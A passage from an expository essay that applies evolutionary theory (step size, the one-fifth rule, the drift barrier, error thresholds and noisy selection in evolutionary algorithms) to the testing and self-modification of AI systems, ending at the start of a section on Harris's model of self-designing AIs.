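Another assumption is that the optimum stays still. In *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014) let the optimum move gradually and found that more complex organisms then evolved through larger steps, the reverse of Fisher's conclusion.

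### The one-fifth rule

In 1965 the engineer Ingo Rechenberg proposed a way for a search program to adjust its own step size. His programs, called evolution strategies, store one candidate solution as n numbers, add a small random amount to each, and keep the result only if it scores better. Rechenberg worked out the best step size for two very different landscapes.

On the sphere model, the score depends only on the distance to the best solution, as in Fisher's model. The formula for the chance of success in *Evolution Strategies under the 1/5 Success Rule* (Agapie, 2022) is Fisher's formula in different notation. The best step is smaller than for a population because the program never loses an improvement to drift. The program makes the fastest progress with a step of about 1.22z/√n, at which 27% of tries succeed. For n = 100 and z = 1, that is a step of 0.12, compared with 0.185 for a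 population.

As the number of dimensions, n, grows, the best step size shrinks and progress slows. At the best step size, each try closes about 0.2/n of the remaining distance on average. In Agapie's experiments, halving the distance took about 3.5n tries, or about 350 tries in 100 dimensions.

The corridor model is a narrow passage. The score improves in one direction, and there are walls on both sides in every other dimension. A step through any wall fails. Half of all steps go forwards, and the chance of missing every wall falls exponentially with the step size r, so progress is proportional to

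r × e^(−cr)

where c is larger when the walls are closer or more numerous. This has the same form as Orr's formula for the best mutation rate. It is largest when r = 1/c, where the chance of missing the walls is 1/e. The chance of also going forwards is then 1/(2e), or 18.4%, the value that *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) gives for this model. Extra dimensions add walls, so the best step shrinks here too.

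Rechenberg chose 20% as a compromise between the best success rates, 27% and 18%. In *Evolution Strategies*, Beyer and Schwefel (2002) state the resulting rule, under which the program counts its successes over a series of tries, lengthens the step if more than a fifth succeed, and shortens it if fewer do. The program does not need the distance to the optimum. On the sphere model, a success rate of one fifth gives about 93% of the maximum speed. According to *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013), two other groups independently invented the same kind of algorithm.

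Beyer and Schwefel also show a run in ten dimensions with a fixed step size. The program improved quickly and then almost stopped, because a step that suited the start was far too long near the optimum.

The rule's target of one fifth applies to programs that compare one new candidate with its parent, and programs that discard the parent have different best success rates. The rule also works only if sufficiently small steps succeed more than a fifth of the time. At a local peak they don't, so the program keeps shortening its steps and gets stuck.

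### Why one change in n is best on simple problems

Many search programs work on strings of n bits instead of continuous numbers. *Monotonicity of Fitness Landscapes and Mutation Rate Control* (2012) extends Fisher's model to these strings, where step size becomes the number of positions that differ between parent and copy. Step size is then the same as the number of mutations per copy, because selection accepts or rejects all the changes in a copy together.

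The simplest of these programs, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, flips each bit with probability c/n and keeps the copy unless it scores worse. The parameter c is the average number of flips. Suppose that the score simply counts correct bits and only one bit is still wrong. The program must flip that bit, which has a probability of c/n, and leave all the others alone, which has a probability of about e^(−c). The chance of success is therefore proportional to

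c × e^(−c)

which is largest when c = 1, so the best rate is one flip per copy on average.

Witt (2011) proved in *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA on Linear Functions* that this rate is best for every linear function, meaning any score that adds up a fixed weight for each bit, provided that n is large enough. Bits can then differ enormously in importance, and one valuable correction can outweigh many small errors. Even so, the expected number of tries is always close to

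(e^c / c) × n ln n

For 1,000 bits and c = 1, this is about 19,000 tries. The search slows as the rate moves away from the best one, following the same curve as in Orr's model of mutation rates. If the average number of flips grows faster than ln n, the search time grows faster than any fixed power of n. Witt also proved that no other algorithm that relies only on flipping bits independently can do noticeably better on these functions, even with a population of candidates.

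In LeadingOnes, another simple problem, larger changes work better early on. The score is the number of correct bits before the first error, so flips after that error do no harm. When the first k bits are correct, the best flip probability is 1/(k + 1), which starts high and falls towards 1/n. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017) cites a result that this schedule takes about 0.68n² tries, compared with 0.77n² for the best fixed rate and 0.86n² for a rate of 1/n.

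### Crossing valleys with occasional large jumps

Doerr and colleagues argue that the usual advice to flip one bit on average may fit simple test problems too closely. They studied jump functions, where the score counts correct bits but drops sharply when between 1 and m − 1 bits are wrong. The program soon reaches a point with m wrong bits and must then correct all of them at once without disturbing the rest. With an average of c flips, the probability of this is about

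(c/n)^m × e^(−c)

which is largest when c = m. The best number of changes equals the width of the valley. This agrees with the digital organisms of Clune and colleagues, whose best fixed mutation rate rose as the valley widened.

For n = 100 and m = 8, the formulas of Doerr and colleagues give about 27 quadrillion tries when each try flips one bit on average, and about two trillion when it flips eight. The higher rate slows the easy part of the search because it makes single-bit flips over 100 times rarer, but that part takes very little of the total time.

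A high fixed rate works only if the width of the valley is known. Using twice the best rate makes the search about 12 times slower when m is 8 and about 460 times slower when m is 20. Doerr and colleagues therefore suggest drawing a new average number of flips for each try from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which large values are uncommon but much more likely than under a normal distribution. The probability of drawing an average of α flips is proportional to α^(−β), with β greater than 1.

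With β = 1.5 and 100 bits, about 43% of tries use an average of one flip, and about one in 53 uses the ideal average of eight. The search is therefore at most about 53 times slower than one that always uses the ideal rate, while a search that always uses an average of one flip is about 15,000 times slower. In experiments by Doerr and colleagues with m = 8, the heavy-tailed program was at least 2,000 times faster than the standard one at every string length tested, from 20 to 150 bits.

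Wide valleys remain hard to cross even with large jumps. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) notes that the time to cross a valley of fixed width k still grows as n^k, and that algorithms which also recombine candidates can do better. Doerr and colleagues also point to work on continuous problems, where heavy-tailed steps may help only if the large movements stay within a few dimensions that contain good solutions. Fisher's formula implies that a long random step in many dimensions is otherwise very unlikely to land anywhere useful.

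A program can also wait until it is stuck before taking larger steps. *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) combines this approach with heavy-tailed steps, so its algorithm raises its usual number of flips after a long run without improvement but sometimes makes a larger jump before then. On some landscapes with several improvements at the same distance, it is faster than either method alone or any simple alternation between them.

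This response to failure is the opposite of the one-fifth rule, which shortens the step. Either can be right, because failures may mean that the steps are too long or that the program is at a local peak. Very small steps can distinguish the two cases, since about half of them succeed on a smooth slope and nearly all of them fail at a local peak. A developer whose modifications keep failing could run the same test before deciding whether to try smaller or larger changes.

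### Directed changes and unreliable comparisons

All of these results assume that changes are undirected. Beyer and Schwefel make this a design principle for evolution strategies: selection should use information about fitness, but variation should not. AI developers do not follow this principle. For example, the usual method of training a neural network calculates which direction of change should improve the network's score.

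Direction matters a great deal in Fisher's model. If a designer can propose changes at an angle of 60 degrees to the direct route, any step shorter than z, the distance to the optimum, helps, whatever the number of traits. The best step is z/2, which closes 13% of the distance. With 100 dimensions, an evolution strategy needs about 70 random tries to make the same progress. The small steps that Fisher recommended therefore follow from not knowing which way to go. A self-modifying system could safely take much larger ones, but only if it actually understands its own design and doesn't just think it does.

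The search algorithms also depend on an accurate comparison of the old version with the new one. Noise in real tests makes small steps less useful because it can hide a small improvement, much as drift can eliminate a slightly beneficial mutation in Kimura's argument. More testing would reduce the noise and make smaller steps worthwhile.

Noise can also mislead a developer who uses the one-fifth rule. If chance affects the scores more than the changes do, nearly half of the changes will appear to succeed, including many harmful ones. A developer following the rule would then keep increasing the step size until the damage was large enough for the test to detect.

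## The drift barrier

Genetic drift keeps selection from acting effectively on small differences in fitness, and this limits how accurately organisms can evolve to copy their genomes. In 2010 the geneticist Michael Lynch proposed that this limit explains why copying errors persist and why some species make far more of them than others. According to his drift-barrier hypothesis, selection lowers the mutation rate until the benefit of any further reduction is too small to overcome drift.

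### Why accuracy stops improving

Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so a variant that lowers the mutation rate (an antimutator) can spread even if it has no other effect. But each successive reduction brings a smaller benefit. Halving a rate of 0.1 harmful mutations per genome per generation prevents 0.05 mutations, whereas halving a rate of 0.001 prevents only 0.0005.

Lafond and colleagues give a formula for the advantage of an antimutator that has no direct effect on fitness:

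advantage ≈ ΔU × s × t

Here ΔU is the number of harmful mutations per genome that the antimutator prevents in each generation, and s is the loss of fitness that each would have caused. The last term, t, is the average number of generations for which a new mutation stays in the same line of descent as the variant that influenced the mutation rate. Selection ends this association at a rate of s per generation by removing carriers of the mutation, and recombination ends it at a rate of r by separating the two, so

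t ≈ 1 / (r + s − rs)

Without recombination, t is 1/s and the formula reduces to

advantage ≈ ΔU

The harm per mutation cancels out, as it does in the disadvantage of a mutator, because a mild mutation reduces fitness less in each generation but persists for longer.

Selection for accuracy is weaker in sexual populations. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains that most of the mutations a mutator causes are on other chromosomes and soon recombine away from it. With free recombination (r = 1/2), t is only about two generations and the advantage falls to about 2sΔU, which is about a seventh of the asexual value if s is 0.07. Lafond and colleagues checked this by simulating populations of 2,000 in which one individual had an antimutator that reduced its harmful mutation rate from 0.02 to 0.015. The antimutator spread to the whole population 6.4 times as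 often in asexual populations as in sexual ones. Populations that reproduced sexually only once every 100 generations behaved like asexual ones.

Selection can reliably favour an antimutator only if its advantage exceeds 1/(2Ne). Suppose that an antimutator reduces the harmful mutation rate U_d of an asexual population by 10%. Its advantage is 0.1U_d, so the condition is

0.1U_d > 1/(2Ne), or U_d > 5/Ne

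With an Ne of 10,000, selection can favour this reduction only while the population gains more than one harmful mutation per 2,000 genomes in each generation. With an Ne of a million, the limit is one per 200,000. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) puts the strength of drift at 1/Ne for organisms with a single set of chromosomes, such as bacteria, which doubles the limit to 10/Ne.

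Below the barrier, the mutation rate tends to rise again. Random changes to repair genes probably damage them more often than they improve them, and selection is too weak to remove mutators with very small effects. Lafond and colleagues consider this bias likely but note there is little direct evidence for it. If the bias exists, the mutation rate settles near the barrier whether it starts above or below.

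### Two rival explanations

One alternative is that each species has evolved the mutation rate at which it adapts fastest. Lynch and his colleagues object that the best rate would then have to be nearly 1,000 times higher in large animals than in most microbes. Theories of the optimum do not clearly predict this pattern. The yeast study that built on Orr's formula concluded that the best rate falls as populations grow, but it rose in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. Recombination also gives mutators in sexual species little chance to hitchhike with beneficial mutations.

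Hurst (2026), in *The importance of genes does not predict their mutation rate*, found that genes for essential or abundant proteins did not have lower mutation rates in *E. coli* or yeast. Selection might protect such genes if it could adjust mutation rates precisely. The drift barrier offers a reason why it doesn't, since a variant that protects one gene among thousands prevents very few mutations and so has a very small advantage.

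Many organisms also have error-prone copying enzymes that work mainly under stress. Some biologists interpret these as an adaptation for producing useful variation. Lynch's group explains their inaccuracy more simply, arguing that selection hardly acts on it because the enzymes rarely copy DNA, and then only in short stretches, so they cause few mutations however inaccurate they are. A self-modifying system's rarely used update procedures could stay unreliable for the same reason.

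The other alternative is that accuracy takes time or energy, and the mutation rate settles where the burden of further improvement would outweigh the benefit. There is little evidence for this outside RNA viruses. Sung and colleagues point out that bacteria divide quickly and still have low mutation rates, and that copying can become more accurate without slowing growth much. Lynch's group estimates that copying the genome generally takes less than 1% of a cell's energy. However, Lafond and colleagues note that this explanation also predicts lower mutation rates in larger populations. That pattern is therefore stronger evidence against an evolved optimum than against limits set by time or energy.

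### Evidence from bacteria to humans

To measure mutation rates, researchers often maintain many separate lines of an organism and repeatedly restart each one from a single individual. Drift is then so strong that almost all mutations accumulate, except those that kill or sterilise. After hundreds or thousands of generations, the researchers sequence the genomes and count the differences.

Way Sung, Lynch and colleagues used such measurements in *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012). They found that the per-site mutation rate falls as Ne rises, and as the amount of coding DNA rises, because more coding DNA offers more targets for harmful mutations. This could explain why some single-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) copy each site more accurately than any known bacterium. These eukaryotes have large populations, as bacteria do, but much larger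 genomes.

In 2016 Lynch and a larger group compared bacteria, single-celled eukaryotes, plants and animals. On logarithmic scales, Ne accounted for 86% of the variation in the number of mutations per generation across all coding DNA. The theory predicts that a tenfold increase in Ne should reduce the harmful mutation rate tenfold, but the measured reduction was about 5.5-fold. The group argued that the true reduction is closer to tenfold, because coding DNA makes up a smaller share of the vulnerable sites in complex organisms. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lynch's group in support of the same negative correlation.

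These comparisons may be flawed because researchers usually calculate Ne from the mutation rate, u. In a species with two sets of chromosomes, the expected genetic diversity at sites where mutations do not affect fitness is 4Neu, so researchers divide the observed diversity by 4u to estimate Ne. If a measurement of u is too high by chance, the estimate of Ne is too low, which creates a negative correlation between the two even if there is no real one.

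Sung and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2016 study by looking at insertions and deletions. The rate of these mutations does not enter the calculation of Ne, and they mostly arise and get repaired in different ways from substitutions. Ne accounted for 89% of the variation across 15 species, and the relationship held after the researchers allowed for shared ancestry. Multiplying their per-site rates by the amount of coding DNA gives the figures below:

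| Species | Ne | Insertions and deletions in coding DNA per genome per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 20,000 | 0.066 |
| Fruit fly | 860,000 | 0.011 |
| *Mesoplasma florum*, a bacterium with a very small genome | 1.1 million | 0.0016 |
| Baker's yeast | 7.8 million | 0.0008 |
| *Paramecium tetraurelia*, a ciliate | 102 million | 0.0002 |
| *E. coli* | 180 million | 0.00014 |
| *Vibrio cholerae*, the cholera bacterium | 478 million | 0.00006 |

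The Ne of *E. coli* is about 9,000 times that of humans, and its rate is about 460 times lower.

One prediction about yeast can be tested without estimating Ne. Some yeasts can live with either one or two sets of chromosomes. If selection maintains accuracy, copying should be most accurate in the form a species usually takes, because selection acts there most often. Lafond and colleagues report that this holds in both species tested. Baker's yeast usually has two sets and mutates less with two, while fission yeast usually has one and mutates less with one.

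Ciliates that sometimes reproduce sexually have the lowest known mutation rates, even after allowing for their large populations. This doesn't fit the formula, which predicts lower rates in asexual populations than in sexual ones of the same size. *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* (Baehr and Call, 2026) raises a possible explanation. Ciliates keep the DNA they pass on through sex in one nucleus and the DNA that runs the cell in another, so a mutation in the first may go through many cell divisions before selection acts on it. Biologists may therefore be undercounting mutations per round of selection. For a self-modifying system, the corresponding quantity would be the number of changes per check, not per version.

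### Vertebrates and the effect of generation time

The evidence is much weaker among vertebrates. Bergeron, Besenbacher and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of the germline mutation rate across vertebrates*, sequenced 151 sets of mother, father and offspring from 68 species and found that mutation rates per generation varied 40-fold. Species with a larger Ne tended to have lower rates, but Ne accounted for only about 8% of the variation, or 31% among mammals. Age at maturity accounted for 18% and generation time for 15%. Since species with long generations also tend to have small populations, Bergeron and colleagues warned that generation time might explain the apparent effect of Ne.

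Weinstein and Roy tested that possibility in 2026 with path analysis, a statistical method for comparing possible chains of cause and effect. Lafond and colleagues report that the results supported a model in which generation time affects both Ne and the mutation rate, while Ne has no independent effect on the mutation rate.

This is a serious problem for the hypothesis as an explanation of differences between vertebrates, but less of one for the comparison between bacteria and humans, where Ne varies far more. Lewin and Eyre-Walker (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, estimated Ne for 120 species and found that it varied almost 10,000-fold. Selection was generally less effective in species with a small Ne, as the hypothesis assumes. But Ne was also correlated with generation time, so the two are hard to separate outside vertebrates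 too. Wang and Obbard (2023) collected 140 studies of 134 eukaryotes, and Zhu and colleagues cite their work as evidence that mutation rates fall as population size increases.

Real differences in mutation rate between animals may also be smaller than they appear. In *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?*, de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026) used only estimates from at least five families per species, apart from a few laboratory experiments. Nearly all the animal rates per generation fell within about a tenfold range. Bergeron and colleagues had just over two families per species on average, so chance probably accounts for part of their 40-fold range. Generation times, by contrast, vary about a thousandfold. De Manuel and colleagues conclude that strong selection keeps the rate per generation similar across species, but they leave open whether drift or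 some disadvantage of greater accuracy prevents it from falling further.

Zhu and colleagues propose a change to the hypothesis that could explain this similarity. Some mutators add mutations every year instead of once per generation, so they do more harm in species that reproduce late. A human who conceives 17 years after puberty passes on 34 times as many of these extra mutations as a mouse that breeds after half a year. By Sung and colleagues' estimates, mice have 89 times the Ne of humans. Relative to drift, selection against such a mutator is therefore less than three times as effective in mice as in humans.

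Their data from eight mammals partly fit this account. In species with longer generations, egg and sperm cells gained significantly fewer mutations per year after puberty. The number gained before puberty tended to rise with generation time, as the original hypothesis predicts, but the trend was not significant. Humans may therefore have more effective DNA repair than mice even though they pass on more mutations per generation.

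Baehr and Call's model predicts mutation rates well without using Ne. It uses genome size, body mass, generation time and temperature, and accounts for 93% of the variation among 19 organisms. When they predicted each organism's rate from the other 18, the figure fell to about 75%. They also question standard estimates of Ne, which imply that some viruses have effective populations of about the same order of magnitude as humans. But 19 organisms are few for a model with four variables, several of which are correlated with Ne, and Baehr and Call describe the model as compatible with a drift barrier.

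### Whether the barrier is in the right place

The hypothesis predicts how mutation rates should change with Ne better than it predicts the rates themselves. At *E. coli*'s Ne, selection should favour a 10% reduction in the harmful mutation rate until that rate falls to 10/Ne, or about 0.00000006 per genome. Couce and Tenaillon used an estimate of 0.0002 for normal *E. coli*, which is more than 3,000 times higher. Lynch's group acknowledges that the theory does not determine the absolute rate, which also depends on how often mutators and antimutators arise and how large their effects are. If antimutators had only tiny effects, selection would stop favouring them at a much higher mutation rate.

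Some antimutators have large effects, however. Green, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential*, measured mutation rates in *E. coli* strains that each lacked one of ten related genes, and found significantly lower rates than normal in four of them. Deleting the gene *nudJ* reduced the rate about sixfold at low population density and about twofold at high density. By the asexual formula, a sixfold reduction from 0.0002 gives an advantage of about 0.017% per generation, or 30,000 times the strength of drift. If only accuracy mattered, the deletion should spread easily.

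The deletion did not slow growth, but crowded cultures of the strain reached a lower final density. A second mutation restored the normal mutation rate but not the density, so Green and colleagues infer that the two effects are independent. The bacteria may therefore keep *nudJ* for reasons unrelated to mutation. A disadvantage of just 0.02% would stop the deletion from spreading, and few growth experiments could detect one that small. Occasional beneficial mutations, which help mutators spread, could also keep the mutation rate above the barrier.

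Saeidi, Sella and colleagues (2026) examined the proposed selection against mutators more directly in humans. In *Dynamics of mutators of arbitrary dominance in humans*, they modelled the seven mutators that researchers had linked to specific variants. The frequencies of six fit a model in which a mutator's only disadvantage is the harmful mutations that carriers pass on, although a wide range of assumptions would also fit. With an Ne of 20,000, a mutator that adds about three mutations to the 37 or so in a typical egg or sperm is already under strong selection.

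Saeidi and colleagues also point out that, under the hypothesis, a larger Ne lowers the mutation rate only if some mutators have effects too small for selection to act on in a small population but large enough in a large one. Closely related species differ so little in Ne that few mutators may fall in that range.

### The resolution of tests

The limited resolution of tests could have a similar effect on AI development. Suppose a developer runs two versions of a system separately on 500 pass-or-fail tasks, and both succeed about half the time. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3.2 percentage points, so at the usual 5% significance level, the developer can distinguish the versions only if their scores differ by about six points.

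If the developer rejected only versions that scored at least six points lower, a modification that lowered the true success rate by half a point would pass about 96% of the time, compared with 97% for one with no effect. Keeping whichever version scored higher would be stricter, but the developer would still keep the worse version about 44% of the time. Twenty such modifications would reduce the success rate from 50% to 40%, a gradual loss like that caused by Muller's ratchet.

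The closest counterpart to an antimutator is a more careful process for making modifications, which leaves later versions with fewer faults. If new faults lower each version's score by 20 points, a process that halves them gains 10 points, which the test can detect. Once faults lower the score by only 4 points, halving them gains 2, which the test can't detect. The developer then has no visible reason to prefer the more careful process, especially if it is slower. The process would therefore stop becoming more careful at a point set by the smallest difference the test can detect.

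Copying individual improvements between versions could further weaken the selection pressure for careful modification, because it separates faults from the process that caused them, as recombination does in sexual populations.

The two limits shrink at different rates, however. Test noise falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so detecting a difference of 0.6 points instead of six takes 50,000 tasks instead of 500. A hundredfold increase in Ne lowers the drift barrier a hundredfold, not tenfold. This is because selection repeats the comparison in every generation. Over T generations, the effect of an advantage a grows in proportion to T, while random drift grows only in proportion to √(T/Ne). Selection therefore needs about 1/(a²Ne) generations to outweigh drift. Drift alone would settle a variant's fate within roughly Ne generations, so selection prevails only if

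1/(a²Ne) < Ne, or a > 1/Ne

A developer who tests each modification once does not get the benefit of this repetition.

The limits become more alike when failures are rare. If both versions fail on only a small share of n tasks, chance moves their scores less, and the developer can detect a halving of the failure rate if the original rate is above about 23/n. This limit is inversely proportional to the number of tasks, as the drift barrier is to Ne. It is nearly 5% for 500 tasks, and detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 23,000 tasks.

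A developer can also improve the comparison without adding tasks by giving both versions the same ones, which removes the noise that comes from one version getting harder tasks. If the two versions differ on only 10% of the tasks, a difference of about three points is enough to distinguish them. A developer can also directly measure how careful the modification process is, whereas selection acts on copying accuracy mainly through the damage that errors cause. For example, a developer could plant known faults and count how many the review process catches. By the same statistical standard, about 65 planted faults per reviewer would be enough to distinguish a reviewer that catches a third of them from one that catches half.

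## Keeping the old version

A developer can store every version of a program and restore any of them exactly, whereas the ancestors of a bacterial population can be recovered only if a researcher has frozen some. Computer scientists have worked out how keeping old versions affects evolutionary algorithms, which search for better solutions by mutation and selection. Some of these algorithms discard the parents in every generation, while others keep the best candidate until they find one at least as good.

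### Algorithms that discard the parents

Suppose an algorithm holds μ strings of n bits. In each generation it makes λ mutated copies of them, keeps the μ copies with the highest scores and deletes everything else, including the parents. Let α be the largest average number of copies that any string can leave. Here each parent leaves λ/μ copies on average, so α = λ/μ. Let χ be the average number of bits that mutation flips in a copy, which equals the genomic mutation rate U.

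A copy has no flipped bits with a probability of about e^(−χ), so the best string leaves about αe^(−χ) exact copies. If this number is below 1, the algorithm loses its best strings faster than it replaces them. To hold on to its progress, it needs

χ < ln α

This is Eigen's condition, U < ln σ, with α in place of σ, the master's advantage. *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* (Dang and Lehre, 2016) states that if χ exceeds the threshold ln α by any fixed amount, the search time almost certainly grows exponentially with n. This holds for every scoring function with a single best string, as long as the search starts far enough from it. If the algorithm instead picks two strings at random and copies the better one, α is at most 2, so the threshold is ln 2, or 0.69 flips per copy.

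*Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift* (Doerr, 2020) gives a simpler proof that also yields actual numbers. With λ = 2μ, strings of 500 bits and one flip per copy, the algorithm needs more than 13 million tries on average, whatever the scoring function. By the same formula, doubling the length to 1,000 bits raises this lower bound on the average to about 17 quadrillion.

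Lehre and Yao (2010), in *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms*, worked out where such a population gets stuck. They used a version of LeadingOnes, which counts the correct bits before the first error. A copy keeps its first k correct bits with a probability of about e^(−χk/n), so progress stops when αe^(−χk/n) falls to 1, which gives

k = n ln α / χ

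Since χ/n is the per-site mutation rate u, this is ln α / u, the same as Eigen's maximum length. With α = 2 and χ = 1, the population stalls when about 69% of the bits are correct.

Stronger selection moves this point further along, but that doesn't always help. Lehre and Yao designed a problem whose best strings are easiest to reach from a population that has stalled about halfway. With an average of half a flip per copy, the search is fast when α is 1.28. If α is noticeably lower, the population stalls too early, and if α is higher than about 1.57, it moves past the right place. In both cases the search takes exponential time. They conclude that no balance between mutation and selection is best for every problem.

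A population that meets the condition can still lose its best string by chance. Suppose an algorithm holds one parent and makes λ copies, with an average of one flip per copy. Three copies are enough to satisfy χ < ln α, but about a quarter of generations would contain no exact copy of the parent. Doerr cites a proof by Rowe and Sudholt that λ must grow with the logarithm of the string length n. For 1,000 bits their formula gives about 15 copies, which cuts the chance of having no exact copy to about one in 1,000. *The Efficiency Threshold for the Offspring Population Size of the (μ,λ) EA* (2019) shows that search at the threshold itself is slow when the number of parents, μ, is well below √n, but fast when μ is well above n^(2/3).

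The condition concerns the share of exact copies, not the average number of changes. Dang and Lehre analysed algorithms that choose at random between several mutation rates, and showed that search fails if the average of e^(−χ) over those rates is below 1/α. With α = 4, a single rate must stay below 1.39 flips per copy. But an algorithm could flip an average of ten bits in half of its copies and 0.5 in the other half. It would average 5.25 flips per copy, and about 30% of its copies would still be exact, which is above the required 25%. By the same logic, a developer could try bold modifications as long as enough unchanged copies continue alongside them.

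Error thresholds also arise in models that don't use strings of bits. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) derives one for evolving populations of Turing machines, which are idealised computer programs.

### Algorithms that keep the best

The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm keeps the parent when a copy scores worse, so a bad copy wastes one try but does no lasting harm. Because the parent no longer needs to leave an exact copy to survive, the error threshold at ln α disappears.

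For 500 bits and one flip per copy, Witt's formula for linear functions gives about 8,400 tries, compared with Doerr's minimum of 13 million for the algorithm that discards parents. Even with three flips per copy, more than four times the 0.69 threshold, the number rises only to about 21,000. The factor e^χ remains, but it now measures the wait for a copy without unwanted flips, which becomes impractically long at very high rates.

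Keeping the best string also stops Muller's ratchet, because chance cannot remove that string if the scores are accurate. Even a single line of descent, which had no protection in Woodcock and Higgs's model, is protected from the ratchet if the parent is stored and the scores are reliable.

This protection covers only what the score measures. The (1+1) algorithm also replaces the parent when a copy scores equally well, so an ability that doesn't affect the score can still decay, as unused abilities did in *E. coli*. A developer who wants to recover such an ability needs an archive of earlier versions, not just the current best.

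An algorithm that never accepts a worse score can also get trapped. Dang and Lehre changed LeadingOnes so that the string of all zeros scores m, and started the search there. An algorithm that keeps the best string must flip the first m bits at once to leave, because it rejects any string with fewer than m leading ones. With 100 bits, an average of one flip per copy and m = 5, this takes about ten billion tries. They proved that an algorithm that discards parents and lets each string carry its own mutation rate can solve such problems efficiently, given suitable settings.

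### When the scores are noisy

The guarantee that the best version survives depends on knowing which version is best. Theorists often model noise in the scores by supposing that, with probability q, the algorithm scores a string as if one random bit were flipped, while leaving the string itself unchanged.

Most of them also assumed that the algorithm scores the parent again at every comparison, so that one lucky result can't mislead it for long. Under this assumption, the (1+1) algorithm tolerates very little noise. According to the summary of earlier results in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024), the search time grows faster than any fixed power of n once q exceeds the order of (ln n)/n on OneMax, where the score counts correct bits, or (ln n)/n² on LeadingOnes. For 1,000 bits, these expressions are about 0.7% and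 0.0007%. LeadingOnes is so sensitive because one wrong bit near the start stops all later bits from counting towards the score, so a single mistaken comparison can undo much of the search.

Antipov and Doerr then proved that the algorithm does far better if it scores each string once and trusts that score. When mutation flips exactly one bit, the expected search time on LeadingOnes is at most about

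n² × (1 + q) / (1 − q)²

This is n² without noise, 1.4 times as long if noise affects 10% of scores, and six times as long if it affects half.

To see why, suppose that noise hides an error in a new string, so the string scores too high. The algorithm then rejects everything until it finds a string whose true score is that high. It must flip one particular bit and score the result without noise, which takes about n/(1 − q) tries. But the noise must hit one particular bit to create the false score, which happens in at most a fraction q/n of tries. The two factors of n cancel, so the average delay does not grow with n. If the algorithm instead scores the parent again at every comparison, noise can make a good parent look bad each time.

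The proof covers only LeadingOnes, although Antipov and Doerr expect similar results for other problems. The proof also relies on real improvements being about as easy to find as false ones. If luck could add more to a score than any available improvement, one version with a lucky score could block progress indefinitely. In *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024) warn that a lucky score can trap an algorithm for a long time, so they score the parent again in each generation.

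Their solution is to make more copies. They proved that a number of copies proportional to ln n lets an algorithm solve OneMax under a constant rate of noise without substantially increasing search time. This works whether the algorithm keeps the parent or discards it, because with that many copies at least one is probably identical to the parent.

Storing several old versions can help even when repeated testing cannot. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (2018) studies an extreme kind of noise that reverses the ranking of strings half the time. Every string then has the same average score, so averaging more tests doesn't help find the better one. If the algorithm stores a fixed number of strings, the search time grows exponentially with the string length, n. If it stores about 3 log₂ n strings, the time is only slightly more than proportional to n. With μ stored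 strings, the chance of deleting the best one at a given step is at most about 1/2^μ. For strings of 1,000 bits, the algorithm stores 30, and the chance is at most about one in a billion.

A developer can also require a new version to beat the old one by a set margin. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) describes this rule for evolutionary algorithms and notes that it reduces the risk of accepting a bad change. The paper also notes that most improvements in a single generation are small, so a wide margin would reject many of them.

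For algorithms that discard parents, noise lowers the threshold. If the worse of two strings wins a quarter of the time, the best string leaves 1.5 copies on average instead of 2, and the highest tolerable rate falls from 0.69 flips per copy to 0.41. A rate that was safe with accurate scores can therefore become too high when the scores get noisier. *Self-adaptation Can Improve the Noise-tolerance of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Lehre and Qin, 2023) reports experiments in which algorithms that adjusted their own mutation rates to the noise outperformed those with fixed rates.

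### Harris's model of self-designing AIs

These algorithms flip bits at random, whereas an AI system could redesign its successor completely. Harris published a model of this process in April 2026. The number of programs that could fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so he assumes that a line of descent never returns to an earlier design. The possible programs then form an infinite tree that starts from one program and branches with each generation.

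Two quantities determine what happens on the tree. The design kernel, Q, gives the probability that program m will design program n as its successor. Q follows from how each program works, so people don't control it. People control fitness, f, which is the amount of computing power they allocate to a program's descendants, and they might base it on an automated test or their own judgement.

Let y_n(t) be the amount of program n in generation t. The amount in the next generation is

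y_n(t + 1) = Σ Q_nm × f_m × y_m(t)

where the sum runs over all parent programs m. Each parent's contribution depends on how much of it there is, how much computing power its descendants receive and how likely it is to design program n. The total over all programs grows in each generation by a factor equal to the population's mean fitness.

Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. If one unit of a program has Z(s) units of descendants after s generations, its lineage exponent is the limit of

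Z(s)^(1/s)

as s increases. This is the average factor by which the whole line of descent grows per generation.

Suppose that program A has a fitness of 3 and its descendants all have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants all have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. B's line overtakes it in the fourth generation and makes up 93% of the combined population by the tenth. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 1.5 for B. In this model, the line of a program that designs good successors eventually outgrows that of a program that has high fitness itself but designs poor successors.

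A descendant can't have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's. If every program has a well-defined exponent, any line with a lower exponent than the original program shrinks to a negligible share of the population. When growth never settles to one rate, Harris uses upper and lower limits.

### Why fitness can fall

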